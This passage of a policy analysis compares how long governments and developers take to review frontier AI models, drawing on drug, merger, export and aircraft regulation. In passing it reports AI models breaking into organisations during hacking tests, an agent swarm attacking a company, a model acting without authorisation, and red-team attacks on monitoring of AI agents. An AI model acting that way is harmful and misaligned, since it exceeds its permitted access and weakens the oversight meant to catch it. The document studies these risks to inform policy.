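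China's system handles far more cases than any Western government does. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) counts 446 national filings and 330 local registrations in 2025. By the end of February 2026, the cumulative totals had reached 796 filings and 481 registrations. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) records another 72 filings and 49 registrations in March and April, which brought the totals to 868 and 530.

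Few of these are new frontier models. Beijing Daily's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* sorts 201 Beijing models by origin, and companies had made 109 of them by fine-tuning a model already on the register. These fine-tuned models still needed their own filings, so the Chinese rules give less relief to small changes to a model than to applications that only call one.

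The procedure is called filing but works much like an approval. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, warns that the regulator may take down public services that have not filed, particularly if they have many users or produce illegal content. AI companion services must also undergo a security assessment at thresholds such as one million registered users, so this requirement depends on a service's reach rather than its model's capability.

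The two-month average is a weak guide to how long a review of dangerous capabilities should take. Chinese officials mainly check whether a service produces prohibited content, which they can do with a list of questions and a required percentage of acceptable answers. No government has an equivalent pass mark for testing whether a model would help someone break into a power company. The filing system does show that officials can process hundreds of cases a year when the test is standard and companies do most of the testing themselves.

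### The EU's deadlines for documents

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce the models' risks, but they don't need permission to release them. The detailed timetable is in a voluntary code of practice. Regulators presume that developers who follow the code comply with the Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

The code's text, in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires a developer to confirm its safety framework (the document describing how it will manage risks) within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model and at least two weeks before release. The developer must also give the EU's AI Office a full report on the model by the day of release. The full report can come up to 15 business days later if the office considers the developer to be acting in good faith and the developer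 promptly submits an interim report explaining why the risks are acceptable.

For example, a developer that notifies the Commission on 1 March 2027 and plans to release its model on 1 June must confirm its framework by 29 March. Outside evaluators would need the model by 4 May to have the 20 business days that are appropriate under the code for most evaluations. The AI Office may not get the full report until 22 June, three weeks after release. The Commission can demand that a developer restrict or withdraw a model, but under this timetable it would probably do so after release.

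The code gives the 20 days to evaluators whom the developer appoints, so this period is not comparable with the 30 days of government access under the US order. The code also bases testing time on the kind of risk and how new the test method is, so a familiar test on a very capable model might need less time than a new test on a weaker one.

A developer can skip outside evaluation if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one that has already completed the full process. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the earlier one on quick benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from minor gains that add no material risk, and the developer must foresee no materially different way for it to cause harm. Model A, the small update in the earlier examples, would probably qualify, but model B, the clear advance, would not.

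After a model's release, the code also requires the developer to finish a new assessment before customers get any deliberate change that undermines its earlier case that the model is safe. The developer must also update the report for its most capable models at least every six months, unless a model has not changed or the developer will replace it within a month. These rules suit a product that changes often better than a single review does, but the developer decides whether a change is large enough to matter.

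### Drug review has two tracks

A company can't sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. The agency aims to decide on 90% of standard applications within 10 months and 90% of priority applications within 6. For drugs with a new active ingredient, it starts counting after a 60-day filing check, so the goals amount to about 12 and 8 months from submission. The agency negotiates these targets with the industry. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* noted in 2008 that no law required the FDA to meet them.

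Priority review goes to drugs that significantly improve on existing treatments or that treat a condition with no satisfactory alternative. The most valuable drugs get the shortest review because waiting harms patients. An AI review that grew with capability would often give the most useful models the longest review, since the model most useful to defenders of computer networks may also be the most dangerous. The drug rules avoid this conflict by setting review times by expected benefit. Priority status doesn't lower the standard of evidence, so the agency has to do the same work faster.

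Drug companies also finish most of the testing before the review period starts. The FDA then examines the results of years of laboratory work and human trials. In the US review of AI models, officials run their own experiments during the 30 days. A government copying the FDA would ask the developer to complete an agreed set of tests first and would check them during the review period.

The comparison between drugs and AI models is weakest in how often the products change. A drug's active ingredient stays the same for decades, while developers replace or update their leading models every few months. By the end of a 10-month review, many customers would have switched to a newer model.

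It's also hard to tell how much deadlines speed up a regulator. KFF Health News reports that average drug-review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, after Congress introduced deadlines in 1992. But the same law charged companies fees that paid for more reviewers. The FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 staff in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, and some of the gain in speed probably came from the extra staff.

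### Deadlines and drug safety

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, has spent years studying whether the FDA makes worse decisions when a deadline is close. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, which he published with Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2008, compares drugs that the agency approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. It uses approval times for all new drug molecules that the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004 (Harvard Magazine, *Prescription for Error?*, 2008).

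The odds that a company later withdrew a drug for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for drugs approved just before the deadline as for the others. The odds of a later black-box warning, the strongest warning on a US drug label, were 4.4 times as high. Both estimates were imprecise because few drugs had such problems.

The FDA then found mistakes in the data. Carpenter acknowledged them in a letter to the journal but said that the agency's own records also contained errors and that the conclusion still held. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that, in the corrected figures, 15% of the 88 drugs that the FDA approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005 later had severe safety problems. That is about 13 drugs, so a few miscoded cases could noticeably change the result.

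*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) extended the work to 1,034 drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. It estimated the chance of approval in each month for drugs still under review. Under the six-month deadline for priority drugs, that chance was about eight times as high in month six as in month four, and by month eight it had fallen to about a twelfth of its peak. Before the deadlines existed, the chance of approval in month six had been unusually low.

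The evidence that the deadline caused the rush is even clearer for drugs under standard review. When the deadline was 12 months, approvals peaked in month 12. Congress shortened it to 10 months in 1997, and the peak moved to month 10.

Carpenter and colleagues followed 337 drugs from the era of FDA review deadlines. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a later black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal, compared with the other drugs. If 5 in 100 of the other drugs later needed a black-box warning, about 15 in 100 of those approved just before a deadline would. The drugs approved just before a deadline also had more safety alerts, but there was no significant difference in how often companies stopped selling a particular form of the drug.

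An application might take until the deadline because the drug has worrying side effects, which would cause trouble later however carefully the agency decided. Carpenter and colleagues tried to rule this out by controlling for the disease, the company's experience and the drug's novelty, and by matching drugs with similar ones from before the deadlines. These controls can't capture every doubt a reviewer had.

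In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reanalysed the 2012 study and argued that it left out obvious alternative causes and contained several clear data errors. After correcting the data and adding more controls, they found that the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, which had an interest in the answer, but other researchers can check the disputed data.

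Evidence from another kind of deadline supports Carpenter's side. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found that drug approvals surge in December, at the end of each month and before national holidays, even where no rule gives officials a reason to hurry. Across the United States, the EU, Japan, China and South Korea, 18.64% of approvals came in December, more than double the 8.3% expected from an even spread. Drugs approved during these surges were associated with more hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents and deaths.

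A drug's side effects have little to do with how close to the end of the year it is reviewed, so the difficulty of the application is a less convincing explanation here. Officials may still leave certain kinds of drug until then. Together, the studies leave little doubt that deadlines change when officials decide, and they make it likely that some of the rushed decisions are worse.

Under the June order, US officials don't approve AI models, so they can't hastily approve one on day 30. They could still cut short the last steps of a review. Carpenter and colleagues suspected that the harm from the FDA's rush arose in the final stage, when officials settle a drug's label and plan how to manage its risks. The last steps of an AI review are usually retesting repaired safeguards and interpreting odd results, which are also hard to do quickly.

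Cohen and colleagues propose two remedies. An agency could be required to spread its approvals more evenly over the year, or it could put some decisions from busy periods in a "holding tank" and review them again before they become final. A holding tank would suit a testing centre that receives several models at once, but it would work only if the government could delay a release or the developer agreed to wait.

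### Mergers and foreign investment have two phases

Companies planning a large merger in the United States must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department, and then usually wait 30 days before completing the deal. If officials have serious concerns, they send a "second request" for many more documents and data. The waiting period then continues until the companies have substantially complied, and normally for another 30 days after that. Officials make a second request in roughly 2% of cases, and these investigations often last most of a year.

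A long second phase adds little to the average review time if few cases reach it. If 98 of 100 merger reviews take 30 days and the other two take 330, the average is 36 days. A single review period long enough for the hardest cases would make all 100 mergers wait 330 days.

Typical review times for foreign investment depend heavily on the mix of simple and complex cases. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies led by the Treasury, has 45 days for a first review and up to 45 more for an investigation, with another 15 in extraordinary circumstances. In 2023, 128 of the 233 full notices it received went on to an investigation. Companies with simpler cases can instead submit a short declaration, which the committee assesses in 30 days. This keeps many easy cases out of the main process.

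If a review covers only frontier models, the share that need a second phase would probably be closer to that of CFIUS than to that of merger control, because the threshold has already excluded the harmless majority. A government that expected 2% of models to need the second phase could run out of testers if half of them did.

Companies can also extend the fixed periods by withdrawing a filing and submitting it again, which restarts the review period. They do this when officials need a little more time and the companies want to avoid a long investigation or a refusal. The first phase can therefore take longer than its official length.

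Merger officials study documents and markets, while AI reviewers have to experiment on a model to find out what it can do. Merger officials can also go to court to break up a completed merger. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model that people have downloaded.

### Encryption exports go ahead unless officials object

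The US Commerce Department controls exports of some encryption products because foreign militaries and criminals can use them to hide their communications. Exporters of certain products must submit a classification request describing the product's technical features. They may start exporting under a licence exception after 30 days unless officials object. Officials who need more information can put the request on hold, and days on hold don't count toward the 30. Companies classify many ordinary products themselves and report once a year.

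This procedure lasts as long as the US review of AI models, but its rules are much clearer about what happens after 30 days. An exporter knows it can go ahead if it has heard nothing by then, and officials know how to pause the review period when an answer is incomplete. The GPT-5.6 restriction had no such rules.

Thirty days is enough to review an encryption product partly because officials can classify it from its description. Its designer knows which algorithms it uses and how long its keys are. The developer of an AI model may not know whether the model can break into a hardened network until someone tests this. If a government treated a model as approved when the review period ended without an objection, it would need confidence that testers could learn the important facts in that time. Otherwise, the models that are hardest to test would be approved by default.

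### Aircraft and reactor certification starts during design

Early in the process, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and a manufacturer agree on which safety rules a new aircraft must meet and how the company will prove that it does. Engineers then spend several years producing the evidence through analysis, ground tests and flights. An application for a new airliner type normally stays valid for five years, which protects the manufacturer from most rule changes while it finishes the design.

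Nuclear regulators work in a similar way. NuScale, an American company that designs small reactors, began talks with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 2008 and applied for certification at the end of 2016. The commission's staff completed their technical review in August 2020. The commission approved a more powerful version in May 2025, after a review of less than two years. The staff already understood the basic design and could concentrate on what had changed.

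These long reviews are also politically controversial. In May 2025, Trump ordered the commission to set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors. He later chose a much shorter period for AI models, both times in response to the complaint that review slows an industry the country needs.

AI developers could use the same method without waiting years. Officials could agree on the tests while a model was still in training, examine early checkpoints, and spend the final review on whatever had changed since.

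The Boeing 737 MAX shows the danger of reviewing only the changes to a product. The FAA certified it as a new version of an aircraft designed in the 1960s. Officials did not fully understand how a new flight-control system could push the nose down, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. A change to an AI model can also look minor on paper but matter a great deal, because later training can give a familiar model a new ability.

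Aircraft regulators have two advantages that AI testers lack. Their safety standard is numerical, and requires that a failure that would destroy an airliner should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. They can also ground every aircraft of a type within days, as they did with the 737 MAX, because aircraft are few and nobody can copy one over the internet.

### Whether approval suits frontier AI

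In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Carson Ezell examine whether governments could regulate frontier models as they regulate drugs. They define approval regulation as a system in which a company must carry out a minimum of experiments and the government decides whether to grant a licence based at least partly on the results. They conclude that simply copying drug regulation would suit frontier AI badly, for four main reasons.

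An AI model is harder to define as a product than a drug is. A drug regulator approves a particular substance for a particular use. A released AI model may behave differently when a customer adds tools, new instructions or further training, and the regulator would have to decide which of these versions the approval covers.

Carpenter and Ezell also point to deep uncertainty about the harms. Drug trials can estimate how often a known side effect occurs, but nobody has a complete list of the harms a frontier model could cause, let alone their probabilities. A longer review helps testers measure the dangers they have thought of, but they could spend 90 days on cyber tests and learn nothing about a danger they never thought to look for.

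Their third concern is that an AI-assisted attack can harm people who have never used the model, whereas a bad drug mainly harms the people who take it. The fourth is that different companies may train a model, adapt it, host it and build products on it, so a single applicant may not control every point where something can go wrong.

Carpenter and Ezell expect that governments can overcome some of the problems by learning from other kinds of AI regulation and by improving the tests, and they don't rule out approval. *Certified Safe* (2024) is more favourable and calls for "earnest consideration" of approval regulation for frontier models, but it also says governments should first make serious progress on the groundwork. It notes that by May 2024 the FDA had already approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI.

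Those devices suggest that the obstacle is how general a system is, more than the fact that it uses AI. Software that looks for tumours in scans has one purpose, so a regulator can compare its answers with confirmed diagnoses and set an acceptable error rate. A frontier model has no single purpose to test it against. In the earlier example of model C, which might cause severe harm, officials could calculate how uncertain the test result was but had no agreed rule for how many successful break-ins should stop a release.

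Most of these objections weigh less against a review that only informs, such as the current US one. Officials can tell a developer about a dangerous weakness without defining the product exactly or proving that every other risk is acceptable. If Congress let them refuse a release, they would need a defined product and a pass mark, and developers would have good reason to challenge both.

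## Fitting the review to training and release cycles

A developer can keep changing an AI model up to and after its release, whereas a drug stays the same while the FDA reviews it. Officials therefore have to decide when to test a model and which later changes require new tests. Developers also release a leading model every few weeks, so even a short review period can leave several models waiting at once.

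### What testers can learn at each stage

| Stage | What testers can find out | What they can't yet know |
|---|---|---|
| Before pre-training | How large the run will be and how well the company protects its computers | What the model will be able to do |
| Pre-training | Whether the model predicts text much better than the last one did | How well it will reason and use tools after further training |
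| Further training | Most dangerous abilities, on a late checkpoint | Whether the final safeguards work |
| Internal deployment | How the model behaves with real access to company systems | How hostile outsiders will misuse it |
| Partner access | Whether defenders benefit, and where safeguards get in their way | What a much larger public will discover |
| Public release | Uses and attacks that nobody thought to test | Which changes the developer will make next |
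| Updates | Whether a change added an ability or weakened a safeguard | How several small changes will add up |

US officials prefer to test near public release. That is the right time to test safeguards, which developers finish last, but it is too late to prevent harm that a model does inside the company or while being tested. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several such cases. In May 2026, Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test of its hacking ability. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had also broken into three organisations.

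A review before internal deployment would examine how much access the model gets, whether monitoring would catch it misbehaving, and who could stop it. METR's *Featured Research* lists one such exercise from March 2026, in which METR attacked the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. There is a lot to check, since Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering in August, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*.

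Some evidence arrives only after release. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risk that its models would automate AI research. METR would probably have rejected the report's conclusion that this risk was very low if it had relied on the report's evidence alone. But by then, about three months after Opus 4.6 came out, METR had run its own tests of the model, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key area of research. METR therefore accepted the conclusion.

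### When a model changes during its review

Suppose testers find a way around a model's filters on day 25 of a 30-day review, and the developer repairs it in three days. If every change restarted the period, the earliest release date would move from day 30 to day 58. If testers only had to spend three days repeating their attack on the filters, it would move to day 31. Restarting the period would give the developer a reason to leave the flaw alone or argue that it was harmless.

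If the review never restarted after a model changed, a developer could submit a weak checkpoint on day 1, train it for four more weeks and release a much stronger model on day 30. Officials can avoid both problems by matching the new tests to the change.

| Change after testing | What testers should repeat |
|---|---|
| Corrections to tone or format | A quick set of earlier tests |
| More training in coding, science or long tasks | Tests of the abilities it may improve |
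| New tools, or more running time per task | Long autonomous tasks, even if the parameters are the same |
| A stronger safeguard | Old jailbreaks and a few new attacks |
| A weaker safeguard, or access for many more users | The full attack on the safeguards |
| Publication of the parameters | Tests without safeguards, since users can remove them |

The full review period should restart only if a change to the model could move it to a higher capability level. For smaller changes, officials would add only the days needed to repeat tests.

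Testers also need to know whether the model has changed. They can record a hash, a short code calculated from the model's files that changes if the developer alters even one parameter. But a hash of the parameters doesn't cover the filters, tools and instructions around the model, so the developer has to report changes to those separately.

### Developers' rules for retesting

Developers used to tie their own tests to growth in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, called for new tests after every fourfold increase and at least every three months. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published that December, called for them after every twofold increase. In May 2024, Google DeepMind chose to test after every sixfold increase and after every three months of further training.

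If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it doubles in about 110 days, quadruples in about 220 and grows sixfold in about 284. A developer releasing a model every 35 days would reach the twofold trigger at about every third release, the fourfold trigger at about every sixth and the sixfold trigger at about every eighth.

Later versions rely less on a single multiple. In October 2024, Anthropic kept the fourfold increase but let improvements from further training accumulate for up to six months before a full new assessment. Since February 2026, its policy has relied mainly on periodic risk reports that cover its models together. OpenAI's April 2025 framework instead describes kinds of change, including new frontier models, important agents used only inside the company, and updates that bring unexpectedly large gains in capability.

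Because these rules are voluntary, the companies can rewrite them. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in 2023 Anthropic promised to define its next risk level, with tests for early warning signs, before training models at the level below. Anthropic later dropped the early-warning part, and a spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" when Obsolete asked about it.

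When progress speeds up, a trigger based on time allows larger capability gains between tests. Under a three-month rule, time horizons grow 1.7-fold between tests if they double every four months, and 2.8-fold if they double every two months. A trigger based on capability keeps that gain constant but requires more frequent tests as progress speeds up, so testers need more staff. Officials could use both triggers and test at whichever comes first.

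### How many reviews would overlap

Anthropic released leading Claude models on 9 June (Fable 5 and Mythos 5), 24 July (Opus 5), 1 September (Fable 5.1) and 22 September (Opus 5.5). The releases were 45, 39 and 21 days apart, an average of 35. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* dates the next pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, to 9 November, 48 days later, which raises the average to 38. Counting smaller models such as Haiku 5.5 would lower the average.

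The average number of models under review at once is the length of the review divided by the interval between releases. With a 30-day review and a release every 35 days, the average is 30 / 35, or about 0.9. The table also gives the average for five developers, assuming each releases models as often as Anthropic did from June to September.

| Review period | Models at once, one developer | Models at once, five developers | Growth in time horizons during the review |
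|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.9 | 4.3 | 1.2-fold |
| 90 days | 2.6 | 12.9 | 1.7-fold |
| 180 days | 5.1 | 25.7 | 2.8-fold |

The last column assumes that time horizons double every four months, about the pace given in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. In February, AISI estimated a slower doubling time of 4.7 months for cyber tasks, which would mean 2.4-fold growth in 180 days. Google may need more reviews than Anthropic. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account on a partisan site, counts four frontier Gemini models between mid-October and 18 November.

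If a 90-day review of every Anthropic model had started on the day the model actually came out, the public would have got Fable 5 on 7 September, Opus 5 on 22 October, Fable 5.1 on 30 November and Opus 5.5 on 21 December. By the time the public got Fable 5, testers would already have had two newer models, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1.

The models would still have come out 45, 39 and 21 days apart. Parallel reviews delay every model without reducing how many come out, but they need enough testers. If a testing centre could handle only one Anthropic model at a time, it would finish about four 90-day reviews a year while about ten models arrived. After a year, about six would be waiting, and Anthropic would probably withdraw the older ones because it had something better to sell.

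Shorter reviews for small updates would help. Suppose a developer releases ten models a year. Seven are small updates that need the 12 days estimated earlier, two are clear advances that need 40 days, and one might cause severe harm and needs 70 days. The average review would take 23.4 days, so the centre would be reviewing about 0.7 of that developer's models at any time, on average.

### The gap between internal and public models

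A review is meant to put some delay between a developer's first use of a model and its release, because testers and defenders need the time. But a review that covers only the release doesn't slow the developer's own use, unless the reported limits on staff during the US review apply across the company. Suppose staff start using a model 60 days before customers get it, and the length of tasks that the best models can complete doubles every four months. The company's best model could then complete tasks about 1.4 times as long as the best public one could. A 90-day review would widen the gap to 150 days, and the tasks would be about 2.3 times as long.

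Anthropic already has such a gap. METR studied the company's research from 12 August to 29 October, and its data included three models that Anthropic had not released. Anthropic finished training one in July, another in August or September, and the last in September or October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. When METR published its findings on 5 November, the oldest had been finished but unreleased for at least 97 days. Outsiders can't tell whether any of the three became one of the models that Anthropic released four days later.

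The gap makes progress hard to judge from outside. In the system card for Haiku 5.5, Anthropic estimated that its models were improving 1.7 times as fast as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR calculated 1.9 times when it added newer unreleased models. Staff with access to the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what they had reported for Mythos 5. METR gave these answers very little weight because staff had put little effort into them and one person's gain doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

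METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. If the estimate is right, Anthropic now makes as much progress in 90 days as it used to make in 180, so a 90-day review chosen with the older pace in mind would allow twice the expected change.

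METR's result could overstate or understate future progress. The tasks are easy to check, so scores on them may exaggerate real improvement, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. But progress could also speed up further as AI takes over more research. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup.

### Why a review may lead to larger jumps

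A developer that pays a fixed cost for each review has a reason to release fewer models and improve each one more. The cost might include staff to support the testers, computing power for their runs, and lawyers.

Suppose a model improves steadily behind closed doors. One day after a release, the developer loses $20,000 a day in sales by holding back the improvement, two days after it loses $40,000 a day, and so on. If each release costs F dollars and the developer releases every T days, then:

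average daily cost = F / T + 20,000 × T / 2

The best interval between releases is T = √(2F / 20,000) days, where F is the fixed cost per release in dollars. With a fixed cost of $12.25 million, the best interval is 35 days. If a review raised that cost to $49 million, the best interval would be 70 days. If time horizons double every four months, each new model would then have a time horizon 49% longer than the last, instead of 22%.

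The wait doesn't by itself create this incentive. If every release waits 30 days, each improvement reaches customers 30 days later, whether the developer releases improvements together or one by one. The incentive does arise if testers accept only one model per developer at a time, because the developer then can't submit its next release until testers finish with the current one.

With larger jumps between models, testers have fewer models to examine and can spend longer on each, and customers adapt their systems less often. But results from the previous model become a weaker guide to the new one, and defenders face a bigger change at once. The government can reduce the incentive to make larger jumps by paying for the testers' computing power and making reviews of small updates cheap.

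### Testing during training

Officials can shorten the wait before release by starting the review earlier. The clear advance in the earlier example needed 40 days: five for set-up, six rounds of testing at five days each, and five for the decision. If testers settled access in advance and did four rounds on checkpoints during training, the remaining two rounds and the decision would take 15 days. If later training made two of the early rounds useless, repeating them would bring the total after training to 25 days, still within the US limit of 30.

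Early testing would increase the total amount of testing, because some early results would no longer apply to the finished model. It would also give more people access to unfinished models with no safeguards, so a leak or theft could do more damage. Early testing therefore makes most sense for a model that the developer expects to be much more capable than its last one.

A government could also ask for an assessment before training begins. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to require one for each frontier training run, Freedom Bunker reports. His proposal also covers models that companies use only internally, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic now assesses the risks before its own more powerful runs, and its Responsible Scaling Officer has to sign off on them. Officials can't test abilities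 that don't exist yet, but they could check whether the company is ready to secure a stronger model and what would make it stop training.

Governments could instead review each company at regular intervals. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) sets out a plan to assess the risk of losing control of AI for each developer as a whole. On 19 May, METR published an industry report covering February and March 2026. Reviewing five developers four times a year would take 20 reviews, compared with about 52 if each developer released a model every 35 days and every model were reviewed. Company reviews would also cover internal deployment, but a developer could finish and release a dangerous model between reviews, so they would work best alongside a short test before each release.

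### Evaluators inside the company

Outside experts could instead work inside the company all year. In September, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The team would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess both its training process and its finished models. He cites bank regulation, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* quotes Altman's promise that OpenAI would do the same.

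Embedded evaluators don't need weeks to learn how a company works each time it has a new model. They can see a model before staff start using it and notice when a developer changes a checkpoint after testing. The government's final review could then focus on the safeguards and classified tests.

METR's 11-week study, which began before the embedded programme and was separate from it, gives some idea of what such access can achieve. The researchers saw scores for unreleased models and data on computing power and staffing, and they interviewed about 15 people. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as acknowledging that its view of what might slow progress changed several times as it received more detailed information. A tester with only one week of access might not have revised its first view.

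The study also shows how secrecy limits what outsiders can check. Anthropic turned down a small number of requests for data and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative from the public version of a roughly 100-page report. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but defends the cuts, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

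Zvi argues that evaluators at the leading companies have not received the full access they were promised, because the companies have intellectual property to protect. A government could give evaluators a legal right to the data and let them send officials a full report and publish a shorter one. It would also have to decide who pays them. Evaluators who depend on a company for future work may be reluctant to criticise it, and even government staff can grow close to the people they work beside every day.

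### A wait before a model helps build its successor

A government worried mainly about recursive self-improvement could delay a model's use in research instead of its release. Anthropic started a trial of this in November. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make future models more capable. Work on safety, security and alignment is exempt.

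Amodei proposes a much longer wait, required by law. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* gives his range as 60 to 90 days, and Freedom Bunker adds that a qualified agency could extend the wait. He compares it to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running out of control. The wait would give people time to study a model before it helped design the next one.

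Suppose a company finishes a new model every six weeks and works on one at a time. With a 14-day wait, it could use each model for the last two-thirds of the work on its successor. With a 60-day wait, it could not use the model on its direct successor and could start using it 18 days into work on the one after that. With a 90-day wait, it could not use the model on the next two successors and could start using it 6 days into work on the third. In practice, companies develop several models at once, so the cutoffs would be less clear.

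METR's figures suggest that a waiting period would slow Anthropic's current progress by less than 40%. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic to AI. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would still improve its models at about 1.2 times the old pace with no AI help, which is about 40% slower than now. A waiting period would have a smaller effect because staff could still use older models.

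That estimate applies to how Anthropic worked in October 2026, when METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training. If models learn to do all the work of training, the newest model may matter far more and the wait could have a much larger effect. Amodei is most concerned about this situation.

Delaying a model's use in capability research, unlike lengthening its release review, doesn't have to widen the gap between the company's access to models and the public's. A developer could release a model the day its safety tests end and still keep it out of capability research for another two months. But rivals could then use the public model for their research, so a legally required wait would need to cover every frontier developer's use of it.

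The rule is hard to enforce. Better tools for finding errors in a model, for example, can make it both safer and more capable, so a company could do a lot of capability research under the safety exemption. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety research, and that Amodei doesn't say who checks the 14 days or whether anyone logs which jobs use the new model. Embedded evaluators with access to the logs could check both the 14 days and which jobs use the model.

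### What developers' own delays have cost

Anthropic has also delayed work at earlier and later stages. It moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Separately, it paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, and it postponed the full internal deployment of one model. The six-week figure applies only to the model that hasn't been trained yet. Customers are waiting on the release pause, which affects finished models and has no public end date.

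In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that developers should slow down enough for safety work to keep up, but not stop. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he considers six weeks substantial because the top US developers are usually within a few months of one another and seldom lead Chinese rivals by more than six to 12 months. Six weeks would use up nearly half of a three-month lead, or between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China. The loss could be smaller if engineers used the time to prepare a better training run.

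Anthropic says it used the time to move staff to security and to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It has not said how serious the issues were. Amodei calls the delays to internal and commercial launches costly but gives no figure. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day he announced the delays, so investors don't seem to have expected a major loss. Tech Trenches notes that the company was joining the MSCI indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy the stock regardless of the delay.

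Outsiders also can't confirm the original training date, so a company behind schedule could describe an ordinary delay as caution. The best evidence that Anthropic really postponed the run is its stock-market filing of 26 October, which disclosed a delay of more than a month to better protect its models from theft. A false statement in the filing could have had legal consequences.

Earlier delays suggest that how much a delay hurts a developer depends mostly on what competitors do in the meantime. Anthropic finished its first Claude in the summer of 2022 but held it back for more safety testing. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and TIME's *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company* estimates that the delay probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. In 2026, Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June. Amodei said the company probably lost a significant part of its lead of several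 months as a result, but it still completed the largest stock-market listing on record that November.

OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September, after its researchers raised safety concerns about the model acting without authorisation. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 by late November. Customers who wanted a better Astra waited at most about two months after the halt. OpenAI has not published what the cancelled release cost, but dropping one model costs much less when another is only weeks away.

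## Whether a more capable model should wait longer

Delaying a model's release hurts its developers and also deprives defenders and other users of what the model could do for them. A government that makes more capable models wait longer assumes that the extra days prevent enough harm to outweigh the lost benefits. Potential harms and benefits both usually grow with capability, so whether a longer wait is justified depends on which grows faster and on how much harm the extra days prevent.

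### Larger harms and more to find

A more capable model can do more damage. A model that writes better phishing emails adds a little to a problem banks and email providers already handle, but one that can break into well-defended networks unaided could give thousands of people an ability that very few have now. After a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, Amodei warned that a more capable swarm might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Some harms are also permanent, since nobody can take back stolen secrets or a pathogen that has started to spread.

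A developer can reduce these harms without delaying the whole model. It can strengthen the safeguards, leave out the most dangerous features (as OpenAI did with Astra), or withdraw the model if it runs on the developer's own computers. But withdrawal can't undo harm that attackers have already done.

Stricter treatment of dangerous models also doesn't have to mean a longer wait. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares today's frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs. He wants qualified third parties to test them for four risks: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could then block or reverse the release of a model with unacceptable risks. If later systems resemble weapons-usable nuclear material, he would consider tougher measures. The proposals he lists raise the standard a model must meet but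 don't specify how many days a review should take.

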